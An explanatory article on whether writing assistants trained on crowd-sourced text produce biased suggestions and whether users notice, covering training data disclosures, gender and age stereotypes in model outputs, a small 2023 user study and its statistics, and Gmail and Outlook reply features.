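# Bias in Writing Assistants Trained on Crowd-Sourced Text, and Whether Users Meet It

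## How crowd-sourced text becomes a suggested phrase

A writing assistant is software that suggests words, phrases, replies or whole passages, or rewrites text, while a person writes. Examples include a phone keyboard that offers three possible next words, sentence completion in Gmail, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT when someone asks it to draft a letter. *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2026) cites a survey in which 44% of Americans reported using predictive text at least somewhat often. Most of these products now use a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text. Ordinary people wrote much of that text, and it contains their prejudices, opinions and habits. Do people who use an assistant trained on it see biased suggestions?

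In *The Future of AI-Assisted Writing*, Pereira, Komarlu and Mobeirek (2023) asked whether tools built on crowd-sourced data produce biased text and whether that is a problem for the people using them. These questions need different evidence. A researcher can test a model for bias without any users, but whether a user meets that bias depends on what they are writing and which of the model's guesses the product displays. Baumler and Daumé point out that measures of bias inside a model do not always correlate with measures of bias in the tasks it performs, so finding bias inside a model does not establish what users experience.

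### Whose writing the models learn from

Most crowd-sourced text is web and volunteer writing, such as Wikipedia articles, forum threads, blogs and pages that Reddit users chose to link to. A much smaller body comes from paid crowd workers, who follow a company's instructions to write sample answers or mark the better of two answers. A third source is a product's own users, through their emails, their chats and the record of which suggestions they accepted. Pereira and colleagues worked with two tools trained on different kinds of text. Google trained its Smart Compose feature on a large corpus of emails, while OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, mainly on web pages.

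The kind of skew to expect depends partly on where the text comes from. Volunteer writing over-represents the people who volunteer. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) cites studies in which Reddit's users and Wikipedia's editors were disproportionately male. Ratings from crowd workers reflect the workers' tastes and the company's guidelines. Work emails reflect who holds which job in the firms that use the product. These sources can overlap, since one product's user data can become web text used to train another. According to *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of pitfalls in security research on language models, the developers of the chatbot Vicuna tuned it on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT.

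OpenAI published the training mixture for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The model is long out of date, but few commercial developers have since been as specific about their training data. A token, the unit in the table, is a word or part of a word.

| Dataset | Share of training mix | Passes through the data | Size in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 60% | 0.44 | 410 billion |
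| WebText2 | 22% | 2.9 | 19 billion |
| Books1 | 8% | 1.9 | 12 billion |
| Books2 | 8% | 0.43 | 55 billion |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 billion |

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages. WebText2 extends an earlier collection, WebText, which *Chasing Shadows* describes as roughly 8 million pages linked from Reddit. OpenAI deliberately sampled more often from the datasets it considered better, rather than in proportion to their size. WebText2 holds under 4% of the tokens but supplies 22% of the training mix, so the preferences of people who post links on Reddit got almost six times the weight they would have had if OpenAI had sampled by size.

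Outsiders know much less about current models. The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including Common Crawl, pages the company's own crawler collected from community sites and elsewhere, interactions with ChatGPT, material written by vendors and professionals, and synthetic text from its earlier models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, similarly lists Common Crawl, preference data for reinforcement learning, chats from users who allow it or who send feedback with the thumbs buttons, and synthetic text. Neither company gives proportions. Synthetic text makes the crowd's influence even harder to estimate, because the older models that generated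 it had also learned from crowd-sourced text.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin collects and grades these summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but have none. It gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and Claude Opus 5 a C, and gives both a D+ for usefulness. AIAL complained in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most developers name Common Crawl without saying which version they used, and that no developer names the websites it crawls.

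Downloadable models also tend to come with little information about their training data. Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 such releases in *What Carries Forward?*. Only three met the audit's criterion for disclosing the subject domains of the data, and only two met the one for disclosing its languages. Disclosure had also declined in some cases. For example, Meta named the sources and sampling proportions for its first Llama model, but its later reports have no equivalent breakdown.

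Makers of dedicated writing tools are no more exact about their training data. QuillBot, which sells a paraphrasing and grammar tool, says in *How was your training data acquired* that it uses public datasets, work by in-house annotators, user interactions and synthetic data. An outsider can therefore tell that a current assistant was trained on several kinds of crowd-sourced text, but not how much of each, and cannot trace a particular suggestion to the people whose writing produced it.

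### From a tendency in the data to a rule on the screen

Next-word prediction links the training text to the suggestion. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates it with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". During training, the model receives the opening of a real sentence and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Early on, these probabilities are close to random. The training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the word the writer used more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, "right" has a high probability, and "around" and "back" have lower ones. To write a longer passage, the model adds one word at a time, recalculating the probabilities from the lengthened text.

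Now take a user who types "I called the engineer and asked" and pauses. Suppose that in the relevant training sentences the next word is "him" 70% of the time and "her" 30% of the time. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct word. If *p* is the probability of "him", the average penalty over these sentences is

−0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*),

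which is smallest at *p* = 0.7. A model that has learned this pattern perfectly reproduces the proportion in the data and adds nothing to it. (Real models pool evidence across many similar sentences, so the match is never this neat.)

The product's designers then decide how to use the 0.7 probability. An assistant that shows only its top guess suggests "him" every time, and would do the same if the probability were 0.51. A chatbot that samples each word according to its probability would write "him" in about seven drafts out of ten. A phone keyboard with three slots might show both pronouns and let the writer choose, and an assistant that shows only words with a probability of at least 0.8 would show nothing.

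Showing only the top guess also hides less common continuations. If an insult follows "the engineer" in 2% of the sentences, more common continuations rank above it and it never appears. Bias in short completions therefore probably takes the form of bland defaults far more often than slurs.

OpenAI's tests show how widespread such leanings were in GPT-3. The researchers gave the model openings like "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and compared the probability of words such as "man" with that of words such as "woman". The male words were more probable for 83% of the occupations; midwife, nurse, receptionist and housekeeper were among those that leaned female. When the researchers added "competent" before each occupation, the average logarithm of the female-to-male ratio went from −1.11 to −2.14. If these are natural logarithms, male words went from about three times as probable to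 more than eight times. An assistant that suggested whichever was more probable after the neutral opening would have suggested a male word for 83% of the occupations, even where the difference was small.

### What developers take out and put in

Developers intervene between the raw data and the screen, starting with filtering, and a step that removes one bias can introduce another. For GPT-3, OpenAI cut 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text to 570 gigabytes, keeping pages that resembled collections it considered high in quality. OpenAI writes that it now also filters out hate speech, adult content and spam, which should make offensive suggestions less likely. But Islam and Zaman cite a 2021 audit by Dodge and colleagues of C4, a filtered web corpus, which found that the filters had disproportionately excluded text associated with minorities. A filter that deletes pages with sexual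 vocabulary, for instance, may remove a support forum for gay teenagers along with the pornography, leaving the model with less of those teenagers' writing to learn from.

After the model has learned from web text, people compare its answers, and the developers adjust it towards the answers these raters prefer. If the raters dislike "him" for an engineer of unknown sex, "him" becomes less likely and "them" more likely. If they see nothing wrong with "him", its probability stays at 0.7. Either way, the raters' ideas of good English, politeness and fair comment influence the model, and a few people's preferences can outweigh a pattern in the writing of millions.

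A blocklist filters the model's finished suggestions. *Gmail Smart Compose* (2019) reports that Google blocked every suggestion containing a gendered pronoun after testing found gender bias in Gmail's completions. The block prevents "him" from being displayed but doesn't change the model's probabilities, so the same association can still appear in words that aren't on the list.

### A measurement from web to résumé

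Guilbeault and colleagues published one of the fullest recent comparisons of online material with what a model writes in *Nature* in October 2025. They studied the stereotype that working women are younger than working men, which can be checked against US census data. The census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. But in almost 1.4 million pictures and videos from five large sites, including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, the researchers found that women were on average younger than men across occupations and social roles.

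Text showed the same pattern. The researchers measured how strongly GPT-2 Large, an openly available model from 2019, associated 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" or "chairman of the board", with men and with old age. Categories more strongly associated with men also tended to be more strongly associated with old age, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models gave similar results.

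In June 2024, they tested ChatGPT as a writing assistant, using GPT-4o mini to write 34,560 résumés for named applicants in 54 occupations. They had matched the male and female names for popularity, familiarity, ethnicity and perceived age. On average, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less relevant experience. When ChatGPT invented the applicant's name and gender itself, the men were still 1.3 years older, so the gap did not depend on the researchers' choice of names. When ChatGPT scored the résumés from 1 to 100, it gave higher marks to older applicants, and age raised men's scores more than women's. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men.

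This is good evidence that a distortion common online also appears in an assistant's drafts, but weaker evidence of how it gets there. Guilbeault and colleagues leave the causal mechanism open. They could not check whether the web text, the human ratings or something else produced the gap, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what is in GPT-4o mini's training data. The résumé test also gave the model more freedom than most job-seekers would. It supplied a name and an occupation and let the model invent the dates, whereas a real applicant usually types in a graduation year. The model is also more than two years old. Stanford University (2025) reported that the researchers criticised companies for relying too much on simplistic filtering, and a filter that looks for offensive words would not catch a résumé that lists a year too little experience.

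Nor would the applicant. A difference of 1.6 years is plain across 34,560 documents and invisible in one.

### Observed bias, perceived bias and encounter rate

Observed bias is bias that researchers, trained raters or automated tests find in suggestions under a stated definition of bias. Perceived bias is bias that users report seeing or experiencing. The encounter rate is the share of suggestions shown that are biased, or the share of users who are shown a biased suggestion over a stated period.

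A writing assistant might suggest "him" after "I called the engineer and asked". A researcher who tries that opening with a hundred occupations and gets "him" for nearly all of them has observed a bias. Few emails contain such a sentence, though. If one suggestion in 500 is a stereotyped pronoun, the encounter rate is 0.2% per suggestion. A person who sees 500 suggestions a week would then have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰) of meeting at least one that week, if the cases are independent.

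Users also differ in whether they perceive the suggestion "him" as biased. A user whose engineer is called Paul accepts it as correct and reports no bias. Another, whose engineer is called Paula, sees the assistant use the wrong pronoun for her colleague and may remember it for months. A third has read about sexist algorithms and sees bias in "him" even though the previous sentence named Paul and the researcher would record no bias.

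People can also read a stereotype without objecting much. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) took biased statements about men and women from Google's Spanish-language autocomplete, which draws on how often people search for a phrase and on their location and search history. One statement was that men need to have sexual relations. The 122 participants rated their agreement with these statements and with well-established facts about gender on a scale from 1 to 5. The median was 3 for the autocomplete statements, meaning neither agreement nor disagreement, and 4 for the facts. Telling participants that some of the material came from AI did not change the median for the autocomplete statements. Agreement is only a rough guide to perceived bias, since a person can recognise a stereotype and still partly believe it.

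"Bias" can also mean several faults in the suggestion itself. Suggesting "him" for an engineer is a stereotype, a trait or role attached to a group. A slant of opinion favours one side of a disputed question, as when an assistant keeps completing "Social media is" with its harms. Baumler and Daumé treat these separately, partly because earlier research found that people's stereotypes are harder to change than their looser opinions. A cultural default presents one society's habits as everyone's, as when a user in Hanoi starts to describe New Year and the assistant fills in champagne and the 31st of December. Misjudged tone, such as offering "Sounds great!" in reply to news of a funeral, need not involve any group or controversy. A user who is later asked whether the tool seemed biased may well mention that reply, but a researcher counting stereotypes would not include it.

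## The 2023 study of 16 students that found concern but little bias

Pereira and colleagues asked 16 college students roughly that question after each of two writing tasks. The study also covered how much help people want from an assistant, whether they still feel the text is theirs, and whether they write faster or better. The students were 18 to 25 years old, and all studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics in the United States. Three spoke English as a second language.

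### Pushed and requested suggestions

The researchers randomly gave half the students a "push" tool, which offers suggestions unasked, and the other half a "pull" tool, which waits for a request. They took the distinction from Clark, Ross and colleagues, who built one tool of each kind for *Creative Writing with a Machine in the Loop* (2018). Their story-writing tool supplied every other sentence whether or not the writer wanted help, while their slogan-writing tool produced alternatives only when asked. Zhang, Davis and colleagues call the same two modes proactive and reactive in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026).

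The push group used Smart Compose in Google Docs. It shows a few words in a lighter colour, and the writer presses tab to accept them or keeps typing to reject them. The pull group used an add-on that the researchers built. A student highlighted some text as context and clicked a button, and GPT-3 returned several sentences that the student could insert.

All 16 students did short exercises with their tool, then took a one-day break so that the novelty would wear off. Each student then wrote two emails of at least 100 words. One was a complaint to a manager, Mr Robert Smith, about office computers that kept overheating and shutting down. The other asked Elon Musk to help pay for a multi-million-dollar university building. The researchers expected the students to know the situation in the complaint from experience and to find the one in the request unfamiliar. They varied which email came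 first.

After each email, the students answered the question "How often did you experience biased or sensitive suggestions?" on a scale from 1 ("None") to 5 ("All the time"). They also wrote a few sentences about whether the suggestions had seemed biased or sensitive and how this affected their writing.

The pull group inserted 54% of the suggestions they requested for the complaint and 63% for the funding request. The push group accepted 35% and 41%. Some push participants found that Smart Compose merely repeated what they were about to type or broke their train of thought, and the researchers think these participants learned to ignore it. *Who Owns the Text?*, a 2026 paper on design patterns for writing tools, recommends on-demand suggestions because unrequested ones can interrupt a writer's flow. Ignored suggestions complicate any question about bias, because they count towards the encounter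 rate once displayed, but students could not report suggestions they never read.

Besides differing in timing, the two groups used different models with different training data, and one group saw a few words at a time while the other saw whole passages. If one group had reported much more bias, nobody could have known which difference was responsible.

### Several reports, one report or none

Pereira and colleagues give the result differently in different parts of the paper.

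| Part of the paper | Result as given there |
|---|---|
| Abstract | Participants did not experience bias |
| Results | The authors saw no evidence of biased suggestions, but several participants reported some |
| Discussion | Most participants experienced no bias; 1 in 16 did |
| Conclusion | Crowd-sourced data does not lead to biased results |

They do not explain how "several" became one. Perhaps several students chose a 2 on the scale and the authors considered only one of the reports serious, but that is a guess. The paper is also inconsistent about which group enjoyed the writing more. Its results section names the pull group, but its medians and discussion favor the push group. It is safest to treat 1 in 16 as approximate.

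In the only complaint reported in any detail, a student found that the suggestions were mostly about academic work and that the tool had even generated a long tirade from a graduate student. The tool was almost certainly GPT-3, since Smart Compose offers only a few words. It is hard to say whether this was bias. Academic content is reasonable in a request for laboratories and meeting rooms, but in a complaint to an office manager it would suggest that the model was skewed toward academic writers. Another student was impressed by how unbiased the text was.

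The authors had seen no bias themselves, so they suggested that the students' reports came at least partly from priming. Many of the participants were in related fields and had heard about AI bias in the news and in academic outlets, which could have led them to see it.

That is plausible, but the study did not test it. The background questions covered the students' use of writing tools, business emails, computer trouble and fundraising, but not how much they had heard about AI bias. The study also had no comparison group from other subjects. The explanation relies, too, on the authors' judgement that there was nothing to report. If a student noticed something the authors had missed, priming would not be needed to explain it.

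The survey itself may have primed the students, because they all answered the bias question after the first email and so wrote the second knowing that the researchers were interested in bias. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* warns that earlier questions can influence the answers to later ones. Comparing the answers after the first email with those after the second would have been an easy check, though with so few students it could only have detected a large effect.

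### The uncertainty around 1 in 16

One student in 16 is 6.25%. To see how far the true rate could be from this, suppose that the 16 were a random sample from a large population in which a share *p* would report bias after the same two emails. An exact 95% confidence interval leaves out the values of *p* that make the observed count too surprising. Its lower limit is the rate at which one or more reports would occur only 2.5% of the time:

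1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.2%.

Its upper limit is the rate at which one report or none would occur only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)¹⁶ + 16*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁵ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 30%.

The result is therefore compatible with anywhere from one student in 600 to almost one in three reporting bias. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) explains that exact intervals are wider than approximate ones because they guarantee at least 95% coverage. But the choice of method makes little difference here, since the Wilson interval, a common approximation, runs from about 1% to 28%.

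The other versions of the result are no more precise. If no student had reported bias, as in the abstract, the exact interval would still reach 21%. If "several" means three, it runs from 4% to 46%. Each tool had only eight users, and even zero reports among eight would be compatible with a true rate of 37%. These intervals also account only for chance, not for whether older people, or students of history or nursing, would have answered differently.

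The 1 in 16 is also a share of students, and it cannot be converted into a share of suggestions. The researchers must have counted the suggestions to calculate acceptance rates, but they published only the percentages. Suppose each student saw 20 suggestions, or 320 in total, and one suggestion in 500 contained a stereotype. The chance that none of the 320 contained a stereotype is 0.998³²⁰, or about 53%. A study of that size would more likely than not find no stereotypes, even though a regular user would meet one every few weeks or sooner. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 500, the researchers would have needed about 1,500 suggestions with no stereotypes.

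### Emails that gave stereotypes little occasion to appear

Both emails went to a man whose name the researchers had supplied, and the students addressed him as "you". Neither task required them to describe a third person, guess anyone's occupation or mention a religion or nationality. The paper prints four of the emails in full, and none contains the words "he", "she", "him" or "her". Even if the assistant associated engineers with men, these tasks would have been very unlikely to reveal it.

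GPT-3 did produce biased text when the prompt was likely to elicit it. OpenAI had found in its own tests that the model associated 83% of occupations more with men than with women. *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (2021) tested the model at its default settings with prompts that named religious groups, and counted completions containing words such as "bomb", "shooting" and "terrorist". Pereira and colleagues also used OpenAI's recommended defaults, but a request for new laboratory equipment is very different from a prompt that names a religious group.

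The authors' choice of business communication has some merit, though. They picked it because they considered it the most widely used form of writing, and a test made up entirely of loaded prompts would exaggerate the bias an office worker sees. Other evidence also suggests that ordinary requests seldom produce the worst kinds of output. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), human raters found that GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version adjusted using human feedback, denigrated protected groups at an equally low rate when answering prompts submitted by customers. Denigration is only the crudest form of bias, however, and OpenAI acknowledged that InstructGPT still produced biased outputs.

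By then OpenAI had made InstructGPT the default on the interface that outside developers used. Pereira and colleagues write only "GPT-3", so their students may have been using a model that had learned from web text alone or one that human raters had since corrected. The version can matter a great deal. *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (2026) grouped text from successive OpenAI models by topic and found 15 clusters in which "rape" or "raped" was a leading term. Fourteen came from models between GPT-2 and text-davinci-002, a successor to the original GPT-3, and in all fourteen the largest share of the text came from prompts about women. One came from the next version, text-davinci-003, and none came from GPT-4 or GPT-5. (The paper's subtitle describes gender discrimination as "transformed rather than reduced", so the disappearance of these clusters does not mean that the bias disappeared.)

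The Smart Compose half of the study is even weaker evidence about crowd-sourced text in general. Google had trained the feature on emails, about 8 billion of them in English according to *Gmail Smart Compose*, and already blocked gendered pronouns in its suggestions. The feature showed a suggestion only when the model was confident enough, and it could remove offensive words before display. *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’*, a 2018 Global News report, adds that Google had banned racial slurs, expletives and mentions of tragic events from its predictive tools. If students saw nothing objectionable, these filters may be the reason. Google is also more cautious in its claims about the product than Pereira and colleagues are about the data. Its help page, *Use Smart Compose and Smart Reply*, warns that such models "can also reflect human cognitive biases".

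The survey question was also flawed because it asked about "biased or sensitive" suggestions, which are different things. Pew Research Center advises against such double-barrelled questions because the answers are hard to interpret. A student who chose 2 might have been thinking of a sensitive but unbiased suggestion, such as a sentence about a colleague's cancer treatment, or of a biased one, such as "him" for an engineer.

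No independent person checked the suggestions. The authors relied on their own observations and the students' comments, and they gave no definition of bias that someone else could use to repeat the judgement. They proposed using an outside expert in future work, but to grade the quality of the writing rather than check the suggestions for bias.

### What the study establishes, and what a stronger version would need

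In the study, a small group of technically educated students wrote two routine emails with these tools and seldom felt that the suggestions were biased. If half of such students would have reported bias, a result of 1 in 16 would be very unlikely. The study also shows that people's worry about bias does not reliably indicate how often they think they have encountered it. Many participants expressed concern, particularly about more complex writing, but few reported an actual case, so a survey of concern alone would have made their experience seem much worse.

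A sample of 16 is not unusual for research on interface design. Zhang and colleagues also recruited 16 people, who used their writing tool for a week, and drew lessons about when and how an assistant should intervene. A sample that small can show that writers dislike interruptions, but estimating how often something uncommon happens takes many more people.

A better design for measuring how often users encounter bias already existed. *CoAuthor* (2022) is a dataset of 1,445 sessions in which 63 paid crowd workers wrote stories and essays with GPT-3. Writers requested help an average of 11.8 times per session and received five suggestions each time. The software recorded all of these roughly 85,000 suggestions, including those the writers dismissed. Although the project did not study bias, raters could apply a written definition of bias to a random sample of such a log and estimate how often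 writers encountered it. If one suggestion in 500 contained a stereotype, the full log would contain about 170 of them.

Stories also give a model more chances to stereotype people, because it can introduce characters. In *CoAuthor*, 13% of the suggestions that writers accepted in stories contained a new name of a person, place or other entity, compared with 7% in essays. One writer had been trying to think of "a stereotypical rich jock name" and called GPT-3's suggestion, Chadwick, perfect. A rater might well mark it as a stereotype, and researchers would need both the log and the survey to notice the disagreement.

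A stronger version of the 2023 study would keep the ordinary emails and add tasks that involve other people, such as a reference for a nurse or an introduction to a new engineer. It would name the exact model, use the same one for pushed and requested suggestions, and ask separately about bias and sensitive content. Estimating a rate near 6% to within three percentage points would take about 250 participants.

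Testing the priming explanation would take a separate experiment. The researchers could randomly assign half the participants to read an article about AI bias before writing, show everyone the same suggestions, and compare the number of reports from each group. If the article doubled the reporting rate from 6.25% to 12.5%, they would need roughly 340 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

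## Pronouns and tone in Gmail and Outlook suggestions

Google banned gendered pronouns from Smart Compose in 2018, after one of its researchers tested the feature by typing an ordinary sentence about an investor. The eight students who used Smart Compose in the 2023 study therefore had almost no chance of seeing it suggest "him" for an engineer.

### How Smart Compose picks a phrase

Google trained the model on roughly 8 billion English emails, along with each email's subject line, the message the writer was answering, the date and time, and the writer's locale. These details let it suggest "Good morning" in the morning and British spelling in Britain. Before training, Google's software removed greetings and sign-offs and replaced personal names and rare words with placeholders. Nobody on the project could read the emails, so the engineers had to check for stereotypes by testing the models'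 suggestions.

Replacing names with placeholders probably made pronouns harder to predict. A model trained without the name Paula cannot learn that "her" usually follows it. If an email mentions Paula the engineer, her job is one of the few clues the model has to her pronoun.

Gmail runs the model at almost every keystroke, and Google required 90% of responses to arrive within 60 milliseconds. The engineers therefore chose an older, faster type of network over the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, although the Transformer predicted emails better. The software builds several candidate phrases word by word, keeps the most probable ones, and shows the best if its confidence score passes a threshold.

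*Gmail Smart Compose* defines this score as the logarithm of the phrase's probability, adjusted for length. The adjustment can hide the model's uncertainty about a pronoun. Suppose the model gives each of the first five words of "Did you want to meet him" a probability of 0.9, and "him" 0.7. If the adjustment is a simple average per word, the phrase scores the same as one in which every word had a probability of 0.86. With "him" at 0.55, the equivalent figure is still 0.83. A threshold of 0.8 would allow the phrase in both cases, but it would block "him" as a suggestion on its own.

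Google also trained a small model on each user's recently sent emails and blended its probabilities with those of the shared model. The blend worked best in offline tests when the personal model had a weight of 0.4. If the shared model gave "him" a probability of 0.7 and the personal model gave it 0.2, the blended probability would be 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.5. Two people typing the same sentence could therefore see different suggestions, which makes a single encounter rate for all users harder to define.

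### "Do you want to meet him?"

In January 2018, a research scientist at Google typed "I am meeting an investor next week", and Smart Compose suggested "Do you want to meet him?" When the sentence mentioned a nurse instead, it suggested "her". Paul Lambert, Gmail's product manager, described the discovery to Reuters in a story that Global News carried. He said a team of about 15 engineers and designers had tried several workarounds, but none had proved free of bias or worthwhile.

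Lambert did not say what the workarounds were. The problem was hard because nothing in the sentence reveals the investor's sex. Suppose that 70% of the investors whom Gmail users write about are men. An assistant that always suggests "him" is wrong 30% of the time, and all of its mistakes are about women. An assistant that picks a pronoun at random is wrong 50% of the time for both men and women. The most accurate rule is therefore also the most stereotyped, and Google's main measures of quality favored it because they scored the model on how well it predicted what users had written.

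Google chose not to guess, and also banned gendered pronouns from Smart Reply, its feature for answering messages with a tap. "The only reliable technique we have is to be conservative," said Prabhakar Raghavan, who had until recently overseen Gmail's engineering. LinkedIn told Reuters that it also avoided gendered pronouns in its suggested replies.

### What the block costs

Smart Compose was then assisting with 11% of messages sent from Gmail.com worldwide. Lambert said the ban affected fewer than 1% of the cases in which the feature would have proposed something. Without the ban, fewer than one suggestion in 100 would therefore have contained a gendered pronoun, an upper limit of a kind rarely available for commercial products. Many of those pronouns would have been correct, since people also write about their brothers and wives. The rate of stereotyped guesses must have been lower still,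 but Lambert gave no figure for it.

Even a low rate of stereotyped pronouns can mean many cases. Google's engineers reported that Smart Compose saved users from typing more than a billion characters a week. If an accepted suggestion saves ten characters on average, users were accepting about 100 million suggestions a week. If one in every 1,000 of these contained a stereotyped pronoun, there would be about 100,000 cases a week.

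The ban means that individual users have to type a few more characters. Gmail might complete "I love" with "you" or "it", but not with "him" or "her". If a man writes that his wife lands at six, Gmail won't suggest the "her" in "Can you pick her up?", although the word involves no stereotype there. The ban was also narrow. Reuters found that keyboards from Google and Apple still completed "police" as "policeman" and "sales" as "salesman".

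The ban also affects research, because it kept gendered pronouns out of the suggestions users saw. If a user study finds none in Smart Compose, that result reflects Google's rule and provides no evidence about the emails used to train the model.

### "I love you" from Smart Reply

Google had dealt with a different fault in 2015, while it was developing Smart Reply. An early prototype suggested "I love you" in reply to almost anything, according to Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015). The prototype had learned correctly that "I love you" is a very common reply, like "Thanks" and "Sounds good", and it fell back on these whenever it was unsure, so it suggested a phrase from private correspondence for work email too. The finished system assisted with 10% of mobile replies in Inbox, a Google email app that has since closed, as *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues,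 2016) reports.

The engineers corrected each reply's score for how common the reply is in general. Suppose a colleague sends a draft report, and the model gives "I love you" a probability of 2% and "I'll read it tonight" 1%. If "I love you" makes up 2% of all replies and "I'll read it tonight" only 0.05%, the first is no more likely than usual after this email, while the second is 20 times as likely as usual. Ranking by this ratio puts "I'll read it tonight" first.

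The same correction would not have solved the investor problem. "Him" is probably more common after "investor" than in email generally, so the ratio would still favour it. The correction removes replies unrelated to the message, but a stereotype is a learned connection between message and reply.

Few people outside Google may ever have seen Smart Reply suggest declarations of love in work email. The company's launch announcement, also titled *Computer, respond to this email*, reports that the suggestions appeared in tests at Google and that employees' feedback led to the fix. Yet the AI Incident Database's *Incident 17* lists Gmail users as the party allegedly harmed and attaches 22 reports, many of them news stories from 2018. Someone who judged Smart Reply by its press coverage could easily conclude that Gmail users were getting these suggestions.

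### Whether the block still holds

Google still offers Smart Compose, in five languages and on by default. Its help page, *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*, does not mention any pronoun rule. Newer features now do much of the same work. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* introduced Suggested Replies, an update to Smart Reply that draws on the conversation and imitates the user's style. It also opened Help me write, which drafts or polishes whole emails, to everyone. On 10 November 2026 Google (2026) began extending a version of Help me write to all adults with work or school accounts, again on by default.

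None of these announcements mentions pronouns. Google's help page for Suggested Replies warns only that Gemini features may suggest "inaccurate or inappropriate information". So there is no public confirmation that the 2018 ban still applies to Smart Compose, or ever applied to the Gemini features. A complete ban would be awkward in a tool that writes whole emails, because a user who asks for a reference for a former employee and mentions that "she ran the Leeds office" expects the draft to contain "she".

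Researchers at Apple have tested models of the kind that now power such tools. *ProText* (Kotek and Sonnenberg, 2026) describes a set of English texts that identify the main person by name, job, title or family role, with or without pronouns. According to Kotek's summary of the project, 100 native speakers from Ireland, India and the United States wrote the 640 texts, which average about 65 words. In April 2025 the team had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite every text twice, once in a journalistic style and once in a humorous one.

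When the original text contained "he" or "she", the models gave the person the wrong gender in fewer than 5% of cases. When it contained "they" or no pronoun, both models often supplied a gender, typically "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. In one text, a family member described a social worker's visit without indicating the social worker's sex. Gemini's humorous version referred to "her presence" and later to "the nice lady", a phrase that a pronoun filter would miss.

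This is only indirect evidence about Gmail, because the models are old, the team used them without any filter that Gmail may add, and a request for humour invites embellishment. But the underlying association also appears beyond those two models. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) tested 22 language models on neutral sentences about occupations and found that the models still relied on stereotypes when choosing pronouns and underused "they".

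### Outlook's logs and 15 interviews

Microsoft's researchers asked which suggested replies people find problematic and why, a broader question than Google's engineers had asked. *I Can't Reply with That* (Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues, 2021) began with records from the web version of Outlook, which showed suggested replies in sets of three. The system chose them from a curated collection based on the 20,000 most frequent responses at a large email provider. The records came from a random 5% of North American users in May and June 2019 and covered 2.8 million sets, or more than 8.3 million suggestions.

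The researchers compared all the available replies with those that Outlook displayed and those that users clicked, using automated word lists to score how positive they were. The displayed replies were shorter and more positive than the full set. The clicked replies were shorter and more positive still, but by a smaller margin, so the system's selection added more positivity than the users' choices did. Positivity correlated only weakly with clicks (0.084) using one word list, and not significantly using the other. The researchers never saw the emails being answered, so they could not tell whether a cheerful reply was appropriate.

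They then interviewed 15 employees of a large North American technology company, including engineers, designers and marketers. Most complaints about content concerned tone. One person estimated that about half of the suggestions seemed impolite because they were so curt. Another said "that's great news" might appear under an email about a death. Only one mentioned that the suggestions were very positive, and that person did not mind. Interviewees also worried about stereotypes, mostly wrong pronouns, and one called it "problematic" to assume someone's gender.

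These interviews cannot show how often users encounter bias. The researchers asked for hypothetical cases as well as remembered ones, and they defined a problematic reply as one that the interviewee would not have written "for any reason", which includes rude or irrelevant replies as well as biased ones.

### How 259 judges rated the replies

To test these complaints on more people, Robertson and colleagues created 132 pairs of a short email and a reply, in seven categories. They took 54.5% of the replies unchanged from a large email provider's working system and another 29.5% with slight edits, and they describe the combined 84% as coming from production. The rest were modelled on that system's replies or came from online media.

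| Category | Situation in the email | Reply | Ratings in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonant | A doctor has found the sender healthy | "That's too bad." | Lower |
| Impolite | The sender asks if the recipient will be around | "No." | Lower |
| Confusing | The sender supplies some documents | "You are very special." | Lower |
| Unprofessional | The sender asks for an email again | "Yup." | Lower |
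| Positivity | The sender promises attachments later | "You are fantastic!" | Higher |
| Cultural | The sender suggests coffee | "I am down for that." | Higher |
| Gender-assuming | The sender feels ill and will see a doctor | "Let me know what he says." | Higher |

Each pair appeared in 12 versions. The sender was a coworker, supervisor, mentor, friend, parent or sibling, and the email either had a greeting and closing or had neither. The recipient was always Jordan, a name the researchers chose because it suits any gender. Six people judged each version, so 259 North American crowd workers gave 9,504 ratings in total (132 pairs × 12 versions × 6 people). They rated how appropriate, professional, polite, positive and sufficient the reply was, and said whether they would send it unchanged. They could also rewrite it and explain why.

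The judges considered dissonant replies the least appropriate, below even impolite ones. The relationship with the recipient mattered less than the category of reply. Judges would have sent 35.6% of replies unchanged to a supervisor and 39.6% to a parent. When they rewrote a reply, they were seven times more likely to add words than to remove them, which fits the interviewees' complaint about curtness.

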